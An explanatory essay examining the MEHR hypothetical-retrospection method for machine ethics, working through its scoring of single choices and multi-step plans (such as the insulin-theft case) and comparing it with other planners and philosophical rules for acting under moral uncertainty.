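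If every attack counts, the tip scores 0 because it breaks the rule. The savings account also scores 0, because the tip would have earned more. The bet scores 0.5, because no other option pays as much as the bet does when it wins. The program therefore places a bet that loses 40,000 euros on average, although it could have earned 9,000 legally and without risk. If opposed attacks cancel out, the tip can no longer attack the savings account, so the account scores 1 and the program chooses it.

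A forbidden option can still discredit a permitted one. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung developed a theory of arguments that attack one another, which has a way to avoid this. An argument can survive an attack if it, or another argument on its side, attacks the attacker. The argument for the savings account could be defended this way, on the grounds that the tip was illegal. Kolker and colleagues deliberately took only the network of arguments and attacks from Dung and relied on Hansson for how to choose between options. But Hansson expects a person to notice that "you could have broken the law" is a poor objection, and a program needs a rule for that.

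### The same choice as expected utility

With only one utilitarian theory and one utility class, MEHR always picks the option with the highest expected utility, as long as no other option ties with it. To prove this, let A be the option with the highest expected utility and B be any other option.

No branch of B can successfully attack a branch of A, because B's expected utility would have to be at least as high as A's, and it is lower. So A scores 1.

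At least one branch of B comes under attack. An average cannot be higher than the highest value that went into it or lower than the lowest, so

best outcome of A ≥ EU(A) > EU(B) ≥ worst outcome of B

The best outcome of A is therefore better than the worst outcome of B, and A also has the higher expected utility. The answer to both questions is yes, so the attack succeeds. The program subtracts the probability of B's worst outcome from B's score. This leaves B with a score below 1, so the program chooses A.

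In the example of Jill, the physician with three drugs, drug A has a value of 90, and drugs B and C each have an even chance of 100 or −100. If drug B would have been the cure, it did better than drug A, but choosing drug A can still be defended because its expected utility was 90 and drug B's was 0. Drug A scores 1. Drugs B and C each score 0.5, because choosing either one can't be defended in the branch where the patient dies.

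So if a programmer gives the machine only this kind of theory, adding hypothetical retrospection does not improve its choices. They will still not depend on who bears a risk and who benefits from it, unless she includes this in the utilities or adds a duty. The result also removes the freedom Hansson leaves to choose among several acceptable options, because exactly one option can be acceptable in every branch, even if the next best is worse by only a hundredth of a point.

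The result also doesn't cover how MEHR ranks the options that lose. Without a rule against illegal trading, the charity's program would take the tip, but it would score the savings account 0 and the disastrous bet 0.5. A manager who read the scores as a ranking would think the bet was the second-best investment.

### Ties

When two options have the same expected utility, the 2023 algorithm favours the riskier one for no good reason. Suppose one option gives a certain 5 and the other gives an even chance of 0 or 10, so both have an expected utility of 5. The algorithm lets an attack succeed when expected utilities are equal, so the outcome of 10 attacks the certain 5, and the safe option scores 0. The certain 5 also attacks the outcome of 0, but that outcome has a probability of only 0.5, so the gamble still scores 0.5 and wins.

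The gamble would still win if it had a 1% chance of 500 and a 99% chance of nothing. The branch that yields 500 would attack the certain 5 and reduce its score to 0, while the gamble would score 0.01. Both options have an expected utility of 5, so an expected-utility maximiser may choose either and wouldn't consider the program's choice wrong. But a person who prefers the certain 5 hasn't made a mistake, and nothing in Hansson's procedure requires her to gamble.

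The cause is a small difference between the question and the code. The second question is whether the option under attack did *worse* in expectation, and in a tie it did not. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* applies the question strictly, so neither option attacks the other and both are fully acceptable. Exact ties may be rare when utilities come from measurements, but they are quite likely when a programmer makes up small whole numbers, as in the library.

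### A small chance of a higher good

Utility classes let the programmer avoid deciding how many apples a holiday is worth, but they also mean that no number of apples can outweigh even the smallest chance of a holiday. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the case for gambling is much weaker if the agent is offered a free apple every day, or if the chance of winning the holiday is extremely low.

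The program cannot take this into account. Suppose the choice is between an apple every day for life and a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday. The attack on the apples from the branch where the gamble wins succeeds, because the apples have an expected utility of 0 in the holiday class. The apples' attack on the branch where the gamble loses fails, because the gamble had an expected utility of 0.000001 in that class. The gamble scores 1 and a lifetime of apples scores 0, just as when the choice was between one apple and a coin toss.

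The fifth library test has the same weakness. The paper puts the harm of other students finding out in a higher class than the benefit of passing, and the system ignores the book. It would still ignore the book if the chance of discovery were one in a million and reading the book guaranteed a pass, because recommending it would score 0.999999 and ignoring it would score 1. An absolute duty not to kill rules out driving in the same way, but here the utilitarian theory becomes absolute without any duty being involved.

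Kolker and colleagues conclude that expected utility "clearly has a part to play". One way to use it would be to put both goods in a single class and cap the value of the lesser one, so that enough apples could beat a small chance of a holiday but never a certain one. The programmer would then have to defend her choice of figures, which she was trying to avoid. The right figures may also depend on information the machine lacks, such as how much money the agent has. Kolker and colleagues say that their framework does not yet deal with uncertainty about the utilities themselves.

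### A likely lie and an unlikely death

A care robot looks after a confused man who wants to go for a drive. If the robot gives him the car keys, there is a 10% chance that he will kill someone. If it tries to talk him out of going, there is a 30% chance that it will have to lie to him. The robot's programmer has given it two theories, one forbidding it to cause a death and the other forbidding it to lie.

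The branch in which someone dies comes under attack because the robot could have avoided any risk of a death by keeping the keys. So does the branch in which the robot lies, because it could have avoided lying by handing them over. Giving him the keys therefore scores 0.9 and talking him out of it scores 0.7, so the robot gives him the keys.

Here MEHR departs from Hansson. It adds up the probabilities of the attacked branches and ignores how bad each one is. Hansson's fallback rule is to compare the most serious violation under each option and choose the option where it is least serious. Probability also counts under his rule, but a 10% risk of killing someone is still far harder to defend than a 30% risk of telling a lie, so the robot should keep the keys.

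The library's last test shows the same thing with higher stakes. Suppose a hospital system can break a data protection rule to find a drug that raises a patient's chance of survival from 30% to 54%. The numbers are the same as for the student, so breaking the rule scores 0, keeping it scores 0.3, and the system leaves the patient with the lower chance. It would keep the rule even if the drug raised his chance of survival from 1% to 99%, because keeping the rule would still score 0.01. An option that is certain to break a rule scores 0 if some alternative is certain to keep that rule, so it can't win unless every other option also scores 0.

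One reason to count only probabilities and leave severity out is that the program then doesn't have to invent a number for how many lies are as bad as a death. Neither a theory that forbids killing nor one that forbids lying provides that number. But Hansson's rule doesn't need it either, and most programmers could say that killing is worse than lying without being able to say by how much.

A programmer can tell the machine this by ranking the theories, which *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* allows. If she ranks the ban on causing a death above the ban on lying, the robot keeps the keys. She could instead replace the bans with utilities in one class, such as −1,000 for a death and −1 for a lie. Giving him the keys would then have an expected utility of −100, and trying to talk him out of it would have one of −0.3. That would also produce the right choice, but the machine would just be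 maximising expected utility.

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) let attacks between arguments vary in strength. In their main example, a seriously ill patient with reduced mental capacity refuses his medicine, and a care robot has to decide whether to give it to him. The principle of doing good supports giving it, and the principle of respecting his autonomy supports withholding it. They assume a score of 7 out of 10 for the risk of physical harm and 9 for his reluctance. Each argument is only as strong as the weakest fact it relies on. The argument for giving the medicine has a weight of 7 and the one for withholding it has a weight of 9, so the system slightly favours withholding it.

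If the risk of harm rose to 10, the system would favour giving him the medicine. The strength of the case for intervening can therefore change the result here, which it can't do when MEHR compares two separate bans. Baldi and colleagues give weights to the facts of the case and refuse to weight the principles in advance. But the comparison still ranks a 9 for reluctance above a 7 for risk, and it is hard to see why a strong dislike of tablets should outweigh a fairly high risk of serious harm just because its number is higher.

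### Can the program explain its choice?

Kolker and colleagues think MEHR could help people understand a machine's decisions, because the attacks resemble the way people argue. Someone complains that another option would not have broken a principle, and the person who made the choice replies. In the library, the system could explain its recommendation by saying that the student had a 54% chance of passing with it and a 30% chance without it. That would still be a reasonable answer if she failed.

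This explanation is useful because it describes how the program made its choice, whereas people often give reasons they thought of afterwards. The program chose by finding attacks, so an engineer can see which outcome led to an attack, which theory the attack was based on and which alternative it relied on. The group also built a web application that draws the attacks as a diagram and lets the user change the utilities and rules. A librarian could use it to discover that the recommendation depends on how much she minds the other students finding out.

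With a single utilitarian theory, however, the explanation adds little to an expected-utility calculation, which produces the 54% and 30% figures that determine the result of every attack. The librarian can still learn from the arguments which outcomes people might complain about, which could help if she has to deal with the complaints.

The program's reasoning is least like a conversation when theories disagree, which is when explanations are more valuable. In Kolker and colleagues' illustrative dialogue, the person who made the choice replies that the alternative was more likely to break a different principle. Their second question doesn't allow this reply, because it covers only the principle in the complaint. The pseudocode comes closer to the dialogue by cancelling opposed attacks, but the worked library example doesn't cancel them.

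The library could tell the student who failed after it obeyed the data rule that recommending the book would have misused other people's records, and she might accept that. But the program chose to ignore the book because doing so kept 0.3 of its probability free from attack, while recommending it kept none. It didn't judge whether the privacy reason was stronger than hers. The 0.3 is the chance that she would pass without help, and she would hardly accept that as a reason for not helping her. The robot would have to give a dead pedestrian's family an even worse explanation, that it handed over the keys because a lie was more likely than a death.

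An explanation is also only as complete as the information behind it. If the programmer left out the chance that the student has already read the book, the diagram won't show that anything is missing. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the program could check the actions of an existing autonomous system. The program's arguments would then cover only the options that system proposed, and wouldn't explain why it never proposed a better one.

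The 2023 paper reports no experiments with users, so it doesn't show whether the arguments help people understand or correct a machine. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes explainability only as a potential benefit. An experiment could show librarians either the attacks or a plain table of probabilities and utilities, then ask them to find a mistake in the inputs or predict what the system would do if the chance of discovery doubled.

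Baldi and colleagues' system recommends an action but lets a human operator overrule it. It shows her the separate positions that the principles support and the weight behind each action. A nurse could see that the reason for giving the medicine is the risk of harm and the reason for withholding it is the patient's refusal, and then ask him why he doesn't want it. But a library system that answers thousands of searches a night can't refer each one to a librarian, so it has to settle most conflicts by itself.

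## How can a machine apply it to a plan of many steps?

Suppose a care robot looks after a patient who needs his heart medicine from the pharmacy downstairs. To fetch it, the robot has to leave him alone for ten minutes, and he might fall. A robot that judged each step separately would never leave, because leaving is its worst option unless it also considers what the later steps achieve.

A programmer could get round this by entering each complete plan into MEHR as a single option. But with two possible actions at each of 20 steps, the programmer would have to write out more than a million sequences. Kolker and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a planning algorithm could do this instead.

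Moral principles also need adapting before they apply to plans. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel point out that such principles are traditionally stated as tests of a single action, and they generalise them to whole plans. However, their method assumes each action has a known result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, which the Manchester group presented at a conference in Detroit in May 2025, applies hypothetical retrospection to plans with uncertain results.

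### States, actions and policies

The paper's example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery comes in two hours.

At the start of each hour, Hal can wait or steal. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying within the hour, and otherwise he faces the same choice again. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies because there isn't enough insulin, a 15% chance that only Carla dies because hers is gone, and a 10% chance that both die.

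A *Markov decision process* is a standard way to describe a problem like this. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward*, a number attached to each move between states. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *horizon* is the number of steps before the problem ends, and Hal's problem has a horizon of two.

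A *policy* specifies an action for every state and time. Hal can steal at once, wait an hour and then steal if he is still alive, or wait throughout. The Manchester group leaves out policies that choose at random because it considers randomness arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Some people would disagree, since tossing a coin can be the fairest way to decide which of two patients gets the last dose.

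If each death has a utility of −10, Hal can find the policy with the highest expected utility by working backwards. In the second hour, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−10) = −6 and stealing has one of −5, so stealing is better. In the first hour, his options are:

Steal at once: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
Wait, then steal: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8

He should therefore steal at once. Waiting through both hours is worse than either other option, because his chance of surviving is only 0.4² = 0.16, so his expected utility is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4.

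The general form of this calculation is the *Bellman equation*. The value V of being in state s at time t is

V(s, t) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

where P is the probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward for that move, and the sum covers every state that could come next.

### From rewards to moral theories

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that designers who teach a machine ethics through numerical rewards tend towards consequentialism, because the rewards measure only what the machine's actions bring about. The Manchester group replaces the single reward with one or more *moral considerations*. For each one, the programmer specifies what kind of information matters, how to judge a single move between states, how to combine those judgements with probabilities, and which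 results are better. The programmer also sets how close two values must be to count as equal, so that the program can stop calculating once they are close enough.

For utility, the information is a number, and the program combines the numbers into an expected value as it would with rewards. For an absolute ban on stealing, the information is whether a theft occurs, and a policy breaks the ban if it has any chance of leading to one. A policy of waiting an hour and then stealing therefore breaks the ban, even though Hal will probably die before he can steal anything.

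A *moral theory* consists of one or more considerations and a rule for when one argument attacks another. The planner's branches are *histories*, complete sequences of states and actions up to the horizon. One history attacks another if it turned out better under the theory and its policy was also expected to do better. This is the same test as for single choices.

The programmer also ranks the theories. An attack fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack over the attacker's policy. The programmer can rank one theory above another if the people responsible for the machine care more about it, or give theories the same rank if those people can't decide between them.

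### Should Hal steal?

Suppose Hal accepts both utilitarianism and the absolute ban on stealing and ranks them equally. The plans to wait throughout and to steal at once then have seven histories in total.

| Policy | What happens | Probability | Utility | Utilitarian attack? | Attack from the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | No | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Yes | No |
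| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | No | Yes |

If Hal dies waiting, someone can object that both of them might have lived if he had stolen the insulin, and that stealing had the higher expected utility. In every history where he steals, someone can object that he could have obeyed the ban by waiting. If each theory counts once per history, the non-acceptability of waiting is 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84 and that of stealing is 1, which matches the paper's diagram. Hal should therefore wait, although waiting raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.84.

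The ranking can change this result. If utilitarianism ranks above the ban, objections based on the ban fail because stealing has the higher expected utility. Stealing then scores 0, and Hal steals. If the ban ranks higher, waiting scores 0 and he waits.

### Counting objections

The formula printed in the paper doesn't produce the scores in its diagram. For a policy π, the formula is

N(π) = Σ P(h) × |X(h)|

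where the sum covers every history h of the policy, P(h) is the probability of that history and |X(h)| is the number of attacks on it. The paper treats this as equivalent to the probability of negative retrospection for each theory. But several histories can raise the same objection. None of the three waiting histories involves a theft, so all three attack each history in which Hal steals, and stealing scores 3 instead of 1.

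If every attacker counts, the score depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose someone uses the weather to split one outcome, in which Hal steals and both live, into four. All four attack the histories in which he dies waiting, so waiting scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. Stealing still scores 3, so Hal should now steal, even though the weather is irrelevant to his choice.

The planner would avoid this mistake, because its procedure for listing histories merges those that are the same by every moral consideration. With merging, the printed formula gives 0.84 for waiting and 2 for stealing. But the procedure keeps histories separate if their utilities differ even slightly. Suppose that when both live, Carla may not notice the theft, may be slightly annoyed or may be very annoyed. There are then three attacks on the history in which Hal dies waiting. The possibility of annoying Carla therefore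 raises the score for waiting to 2.52, which means that Hal should steal.

Counting each theory at most once per history avoids all this, and the results of the group's experiment fit that way of counting too.

### How the planner searches

The planner first discards any policy if another is at least as good by every consideration and better by at least one. For example, it discards waiting an hour and then stealing, because stealing at once breaks the same ban and has a higher expected utility. The planner does not use the ranking of the theories at this stage.

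The planner avoids examining every possible policy by exploring outwards from the initial state, guided by the programmer's rough estimate of how well things could go from each state. As it reaches new states, it works backwards to update the values of earlier ones. It keeps several sets of values for each state, because a policy that is good for Hal may be bad for Carla. The search ends when no unexplored state could belong to an unbeaten policy and the values have stopped changing. The planner then lists the histories of the remaining policies, works out the attacks and chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

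Discarding policies first would have kept the charity's investment program from placing its disastrous bet. The savings account is just as legal as the bet and earns more on average, so the planner would drop the bet before considering any arguments. That would leave the illegal tip and the savings account. One can object that the tip is illegal and that the account earns less, so both score 1. The planner can't choose between them unless someone ranks the ban on illegal trading above making money.

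### A budget for being good

Most machines also have a non-moral job to do. A company's investment system might do the most good by giving money to charity until the company went bankrupt, but no company would install a system that did this. The programmer can therefore specify goal states, a cost for every move and a *budget*, which limits the expected cost of a policy. The planner considers only policies within the budget and picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability. If several are tied, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

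A policy may depend on the time as well as the state, so the investment system can give to charity for a few rounds and then go back to earning money. If the policy depended only on the state, the system would have to give every time or never.

The budget also affects what non-acceptability means. A score of 0 means only that the planner found no better policy that met the goal within the budget. In one version of the insulin case, the group made Carla's welfare the only moral theory, but gave Hal the goal of getting insulin within a limited expected time. The planner chose a policy that exposed her to some risk, and its non-acceptability was 0. It was still 0 when the group added a ban on stealing, although the chosen policy broke the ban. Policies that would have kept Carla safe were over the budget, so the planner had removed them before they could be used in an objection. If Carla died,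 her family could still reasonably object that Hal should have waited.

### The experiment

The group tested the planner on a longer version of the insulin case. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and Hal makes a decision every ten minutes. He has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested, after which he can only wait. While he searches the house, he can leave money for her. If he takes her insulin, she has a 10% chance of dying in each step until he replaces it after the delivery.

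This problem has 286 combinations of state and time. On a 2020 MacBook Air, the planner took between 44 and 59 milliseconds. Eight policies remained after the first stage, and four remained when there was a budget. The programmer's estimates saved little work, because the planner still explored 243 of the 286 combinations, and 271 with a budget.

One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the two theories ranked equally, Hal stole the insulin, with a non-acceptability score of 0.109. He also stole it when his own welfare ranked first, and the score fell to 0. When Carla's welfare ranked first, he waited, also with a score of 0, because that ranking gives her safety absolute priority, however small the risk to her.

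*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* suggests that the 0.109 probably reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but its other results imply that all of it must come from objections on Carla's behalf. When Hal's welfare ranks first, the chosen policy gives Hal and Carla the same expected utilities and scores 0. An objection on Hal's behalf would still succeed under that ranking, because no theory ranks above his, so the score of 0 means there is no such objection.

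The score is the probability that Hal's theft kills Carla. Hal gets the insulin only if he survives the walk, avoids arrest and survives the search, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla may then have to go without insulin for the remaining 18 steps, and her chance of dying in that time is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The score is therefore 0.128 × 0.85 = 0.109.

The paper says that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. His risk is greater at the start, but once he is in Carla's kitchen holding her insulin, taking it will save him and probably kill her. Many people would say he should put it back. Under the method, he would steal even if the theft were certain to kill her. The score for stealing would rise only to 0.128, while waiting would score almost 1, because he would almost certainly die, and whenever he did, someone could object that stealing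 had given him a better chance.

Adding an absolute ban on stealing, with all three theories ranked equally, raises the score to 0.237, made up of 0.109 for the risk to Carla and 0.128 for the chance that Hal steals. Hal still chooses to steal, although the same ban was enough to make him wait in the two-hour version. The ban counts for much less here because he will probably die or be arrested before he can steal, whereas in the two-hour version he was certain to commit the theft if he chose to.

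The group also tested a rule that allows theft if Hal compensates Carla. He left the larger sum, which had a 70% chance of covering the cost, and the score was 0.147. The paper takes this as a sign that compensation makes the theft more acceptable. But its table ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's in this test and equal to his in the test of the ban, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The table may have the ranking wrong, because equal ranks should give 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147, exactly the printed score. If Carla's welfare ranked lower, the objections on her behalf would fail, and the score should be only about 0.038.

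### Plans that come undone

A machine that uses this planner can change its decision for no good reason. In the earlier two-hour version, with utilitarianism and the ban ranked equally, if Carla's house is locked for the first hour, Hal has to wait and can only decide whether to steal in the second.

If he plans to steal, he will break the ban only if he lives long enough, so this plan scores 0.4. If he plans to keep waiting, he has an 84% chance of dying. Every death is open to the objection that stealing had a higher expected utility, so that plan scores 0.84. He should therefore plan to steal, because that plan has the lower score.

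An hour later, Hal is alive and the door is open. If he runs the planner again, stealing scores 1 because it is certain to break the ban, and waiting scores 0.6 because it has a 60% chance of killing him, so he should now wait. He has learned only that he survived the first hour, which his plan already allowed for, yet he has abandoned the plan halfway, like the woman in the draw. Someone who maximised expected utility would steal, whether he decided in advance or at the door.

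Much of the trouble comes from how the planner treats deaths in the first hour. It counts them against the plan to keep waiting, even though Hal would have died then whichever plan he had made. The planner could ignore harm that happens before the two plans differ. Planning to wait would then score 0.24 and planning to steal 0.4, so Hal would wait from the start and have no reason to change his mind. This would fix Hal's case but might not prevent every reversal.

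The planner assumes that the agent will carry out its policy, but Hansson does not assume this about people. Engineers can make a machine stick to its policy, but they usually want it to plan again when something unexpected happens. A designer who allows replanning can't assume that the machine will carry out the plan she approved.

### Judging only from the end

Hansson lets the agent look back from any point on a branch, while the planner looks back only from the end. Harm along the way still counts, because the value of a history includes every move in it. But utilities are added together, so lowering someone's utility by 5 and later raising it by 5 has the same value as leaving them alone. With a simple utilitarian theory, the planner therefore ignores unhappiness that it has since compensated for, a point the group had been unsure about in 2023.

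Suppose a hospital robot's plan leaves a patient in pain for six months and then gives him a treatment that more than makes up for it. Someone judging the plan from the fifth month would naturally ask whether he could have had the treatment sooner, or whether anyone had consulted him. A programmer judging it from the end may see only a positive total. She could add a theory that forbids leaving a patient in severe pain, but only if she had thought of the problem beforehand.

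### How far can it scale?

The Manchester group recommends the planner only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If every action has two possible results, a policy can have about a thousand histories after 10 steps and a million after 20. Comparing two 20-step policies history by history would take about a trillion comparisons, unless many of the histories could be merged.

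The number of states can grow just as quickly. Simon Kolker's published code, *The Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) Planner*, can generate random test problems in which every sequence of events leads to a new state. With two actions and two possible results for each, there are 21 states over two steps and about 1.4 million over ten. The insulin problem stays small because different sequences often lead to the same state.

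The group suggests looking only a few steps ahead or examining a random sample of histories. Sampling suits the planner's score fairly well, because a very unlikely history adds little to the score. But sampling would be a poor way to carry out Hansson's procedure, which requires the factory owner to consider a fire even if its probability is only 2%. A sample of 20 histories would miss that fire about two times in three.

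As with single choices, the programmer has to supply the probabilities and the moral theories. In the insulin case, the group made up the probabilities. That is fine for a test, but the experiment shows only how the planner behaves once it has them. A hospital would have to estimate the probabilities, and an error in estimating Carla's chance of dying could matter more than the choice between moral theories.

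### Other planners

In a planner that Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 2021, the programmer chooses one moral principle, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies it. In an example for *Morality.js*, a software library based on their work, an agent has to cross a grid of 15 squares under a "divine command theory" that forbids three of them. The moral principle limits how the agent can pursue its goal, whereas the budget in the Manchester planner limits how much the agent can spend on acting morally.

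The difference matters most when no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues' planner may then report that there is no solution, while the Manchester planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. Having some policy is better when a car's brakes have failed, but a robot deciding whether to enter a neighbour's house may do better to stop and ask a person.

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker consider agents whose results depend partly on what others do. They express values as ranked statements about how events unfold over time, such as "Carla is never without insulin". An agent can compare plans optimistically, pessimistically or by the responsibility it expects to bear for a bad result. Avoiding blame this way is close to Hansson's idea of a decision one can defend afterwards. But their method doesn't use probabilities, so it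 can't distinguish a 2% chance of a fire from a 40% chance.

So far, the published evidence for the Manchester planner comes from variations on the insulin case. Kolker's website describes him as a PhD candidate and lists no thesis or later test, but it omits the 2025 paper and so may be out of date. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow ranked moral norms over a series of decisions, could provide a broader test. A particularly useful test would compare the planner with one that maximises expected utility, on problems where people have already said what the agent should do.

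## How does it compare with other ways of acting when moral theories disagree?

In the insulin case, the planner had to combine a theory that favours stealing with one that forbids it. Philosophers have proposed several other rules for someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Catholic theologians argued over similar questions from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, but modern philosophers long neglected them. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that discussed the subject at length.

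Suppose a health official can fund one of three projects and knows what each would achieve. Project A is blood-pressure screening for the whole city, B is a clinic in the poorest district, and C is a nurse for a homeless shelter. Under theory 1, she should improve total health as much as possible. Under theory 2, she should help the people who are worst off. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct.

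| Project | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness | MEHR score, counting each theory once | MEHR score, counting every attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (screening) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B (clinic) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| C (nurse) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Under each theory, the clinic is almost as good as the best project. Most people would probably fund it, but several of the rules do not allow her to.

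### Averaging across theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's default rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The official multiplies each project's choiceworthiness on a theory by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results:

EC(option) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Here c₁ is her credence in theory 1 and v₁ is the option's value under that theory. The clinic scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 and the other two projects each score 5, so she funds the clinic.

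The main argument for this rule is that people already average over other things they are unsure about. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. Anyone who wants a separate one for morality therefore has to explain why. Jill, the physician with three drugs, was right to prescribe drug A although she knew that one of the others was better. Similarly, the official knows that some project is slightly better than the clinic, but if she guesses wrongly which one it is, she loses far more than she could have gained.

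The rule also accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. In Makins's example, someone thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but might be seriously wrong. She has good reason to stop, because she would give up only a slightly tastier meal. People wear seat belts for the same reason, even though they don't expect to crash.

### Following a single theory

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a simpler rule called *My Favourite Theory*, under which a person follows the theory they have most credence in. If the official's credence in theory 1 rose to 51%, she would fund the screening. With equal credences she could follow either theory, but she still couldn't fund the clinic.

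This rule never requires her to compare values across theories, and it lets her explain her choice using her theory's reasons. Gustafsson and Torpman themselves discuss a case that shows its weakness, and *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) retells it. On a theory with 51% credence, one act is slightly nasty and the alternative is okay. On a theory with 49% credence, the first act is saintly and the alternative is terrible. The rule requires the alternative, despite the 49% chance that it is a terrible wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that this objection compares wrongs across theories, which they think is impossible. Van de Poel doubts that such comparisons work in general, but he notes that this one requires only that something terrible is worse than something slightly nasty.

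According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can recommend a series of actions that is worse in expectation than another available series, on every theory the agent takes seriously. For instance, someone whose favourite theory changes as she reads more philosophy might pay to sign a contract in March and pay again to cancel it in June, which is worse on both theories than keeping her money.

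A related rule, *My Favourite Option*, is to choose the option most likely to be right. The screening and the nurse each have a 50% chance of being right, and the clinic has no chance because no theory ranks it first. Jill could not prescribe drug A under this rule either.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson argue that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do, so they reject the search for a rule. If theory 1 is correct, the official ought to fund the screening, even if she is convinced of theory 2. This view has an advantage over hypothetical retrospection in the case of the prison official who sees nothing wrong with isolation cells. Hansson's procedure lets him sign the contract because it relies on his present values. On Harman and Weatherson's view, he ought not to sign if isolation is cruel, even if he sincerely believes it is acceptable.

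One argument for Harman and Weatherson's view is that ignorance about morality does not excuse people the way ignorance about facts does. Another is that a good person cares about her patients or her friends, and it seems odd to care instead about "doing whatever is right". Van de Poel accepts neither as a reason to ignore moral uncertainty. Someone may think about a question as carefully as she can and still not know the answer, and it is hard to see what more she could do to avoid blame. Harman and Weatherson's view also leaves the health official without usable advice. She can't follow "fund the project that the true theory favours" without knowing which theory is true, just as Jill couldn't follow "prescribe whichever drug is the cure" without knowing which drug that was.

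### Voting and bargaining

Some moral theories only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another. Several philosophers have proposed treating such theories like voters, who also usually submit only a ranking. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the *Borda count* for these cases. Each theory's lowest-ranked option gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on, and the official weights each theory's points by her credence in it. All three projects then tie at an average of 2 points, because the Borda count doesn't measure how close the clinic comes to being best.

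Toby Newberry and Toby Ord develop the idea of a moral parliament. The official imagines that each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and that the delegates debate and make deals before they vote. Under simple majority voting, a theory with 51% of the seats could win every vote. To prevent this, one version makes a motion's chance of passing equal to its share of the votes. If each side votes for its own favourite, there is an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5 on average to either side. Both sides prefer the clinic, which is worth 9 to each, so they agree on it.

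Delegates can also trade votes across decisions. Those who care little about hospital parking but a great deal about organ donation could give way on parking in return for support on donation. Rules that consider one choice at a time cannot produce such a deal.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore a mathematical version that treats the theories as bargainers dividing the gains from an agreement. The economist John Nash proposed measuring each party's gain from what it would get without an agreement, then choosing the option with the highest product of gains. Suppose the official would toss a coin between A and C if there were no agreement. The coin toss is worth an average of 5 under each theory, and the clinic is worth 4 more, so the product is 4 × 4 = 16. Each of the other two projects is worse than the coin toss under one of the theories. If her credences were unequal, she could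 raise each gain to the power of her credence in that theory before multiplying.

Bargaining doesn't require the theories to share a scale, because multiplying every value on theory 1 by 1,000 would multiply every product by 1,000 and leave the choice unchanged. But the result does depend on what happens without an agreement. If the screening is already running and would continue, the clinic would leave the theory 1 side slightly worse off, so the official would have to keep the screening. Whoever decides what counts as "no agreement" can therefore determine the result.

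### Why MEHR turns down the compromise

MEHR counts one objection against a project for each theory on which another project would have been better. The screening and the nurse each face one objection and the clinic faces two, so the clinic has the worst score. Counting every attacker separately would give all three projects a score of 2. The 2023 version considers only whether an outcome suffers any attack, and it also gives the three equal scores.

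When outcomes are certain and the theories rank equally, these scores reproduce two older rules. An option faces no objection under a theory only if it is the best option on that theory. Counting each theory once therefore selects the option that is best on the most theories, as My Favourite Option does with equal credences. Counting every attacker adds up how many options each theory ranks above a given option, which is equivalent to a Borda count in which the lowest total wins.

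A compromise like the clinic would lose with other numbers too. The planner starts by discarding any option that is no better than another on any theory and worse on at least one. With two theories, if one remaining option is better than another on one theory, it must be worse on the other, so each attacks the other exactly once. If every attacker counts, all the remaining options tie. If each theory counts once, the two extremes score 1 and every compromise between them scores 2, because it is attacked on both theories.

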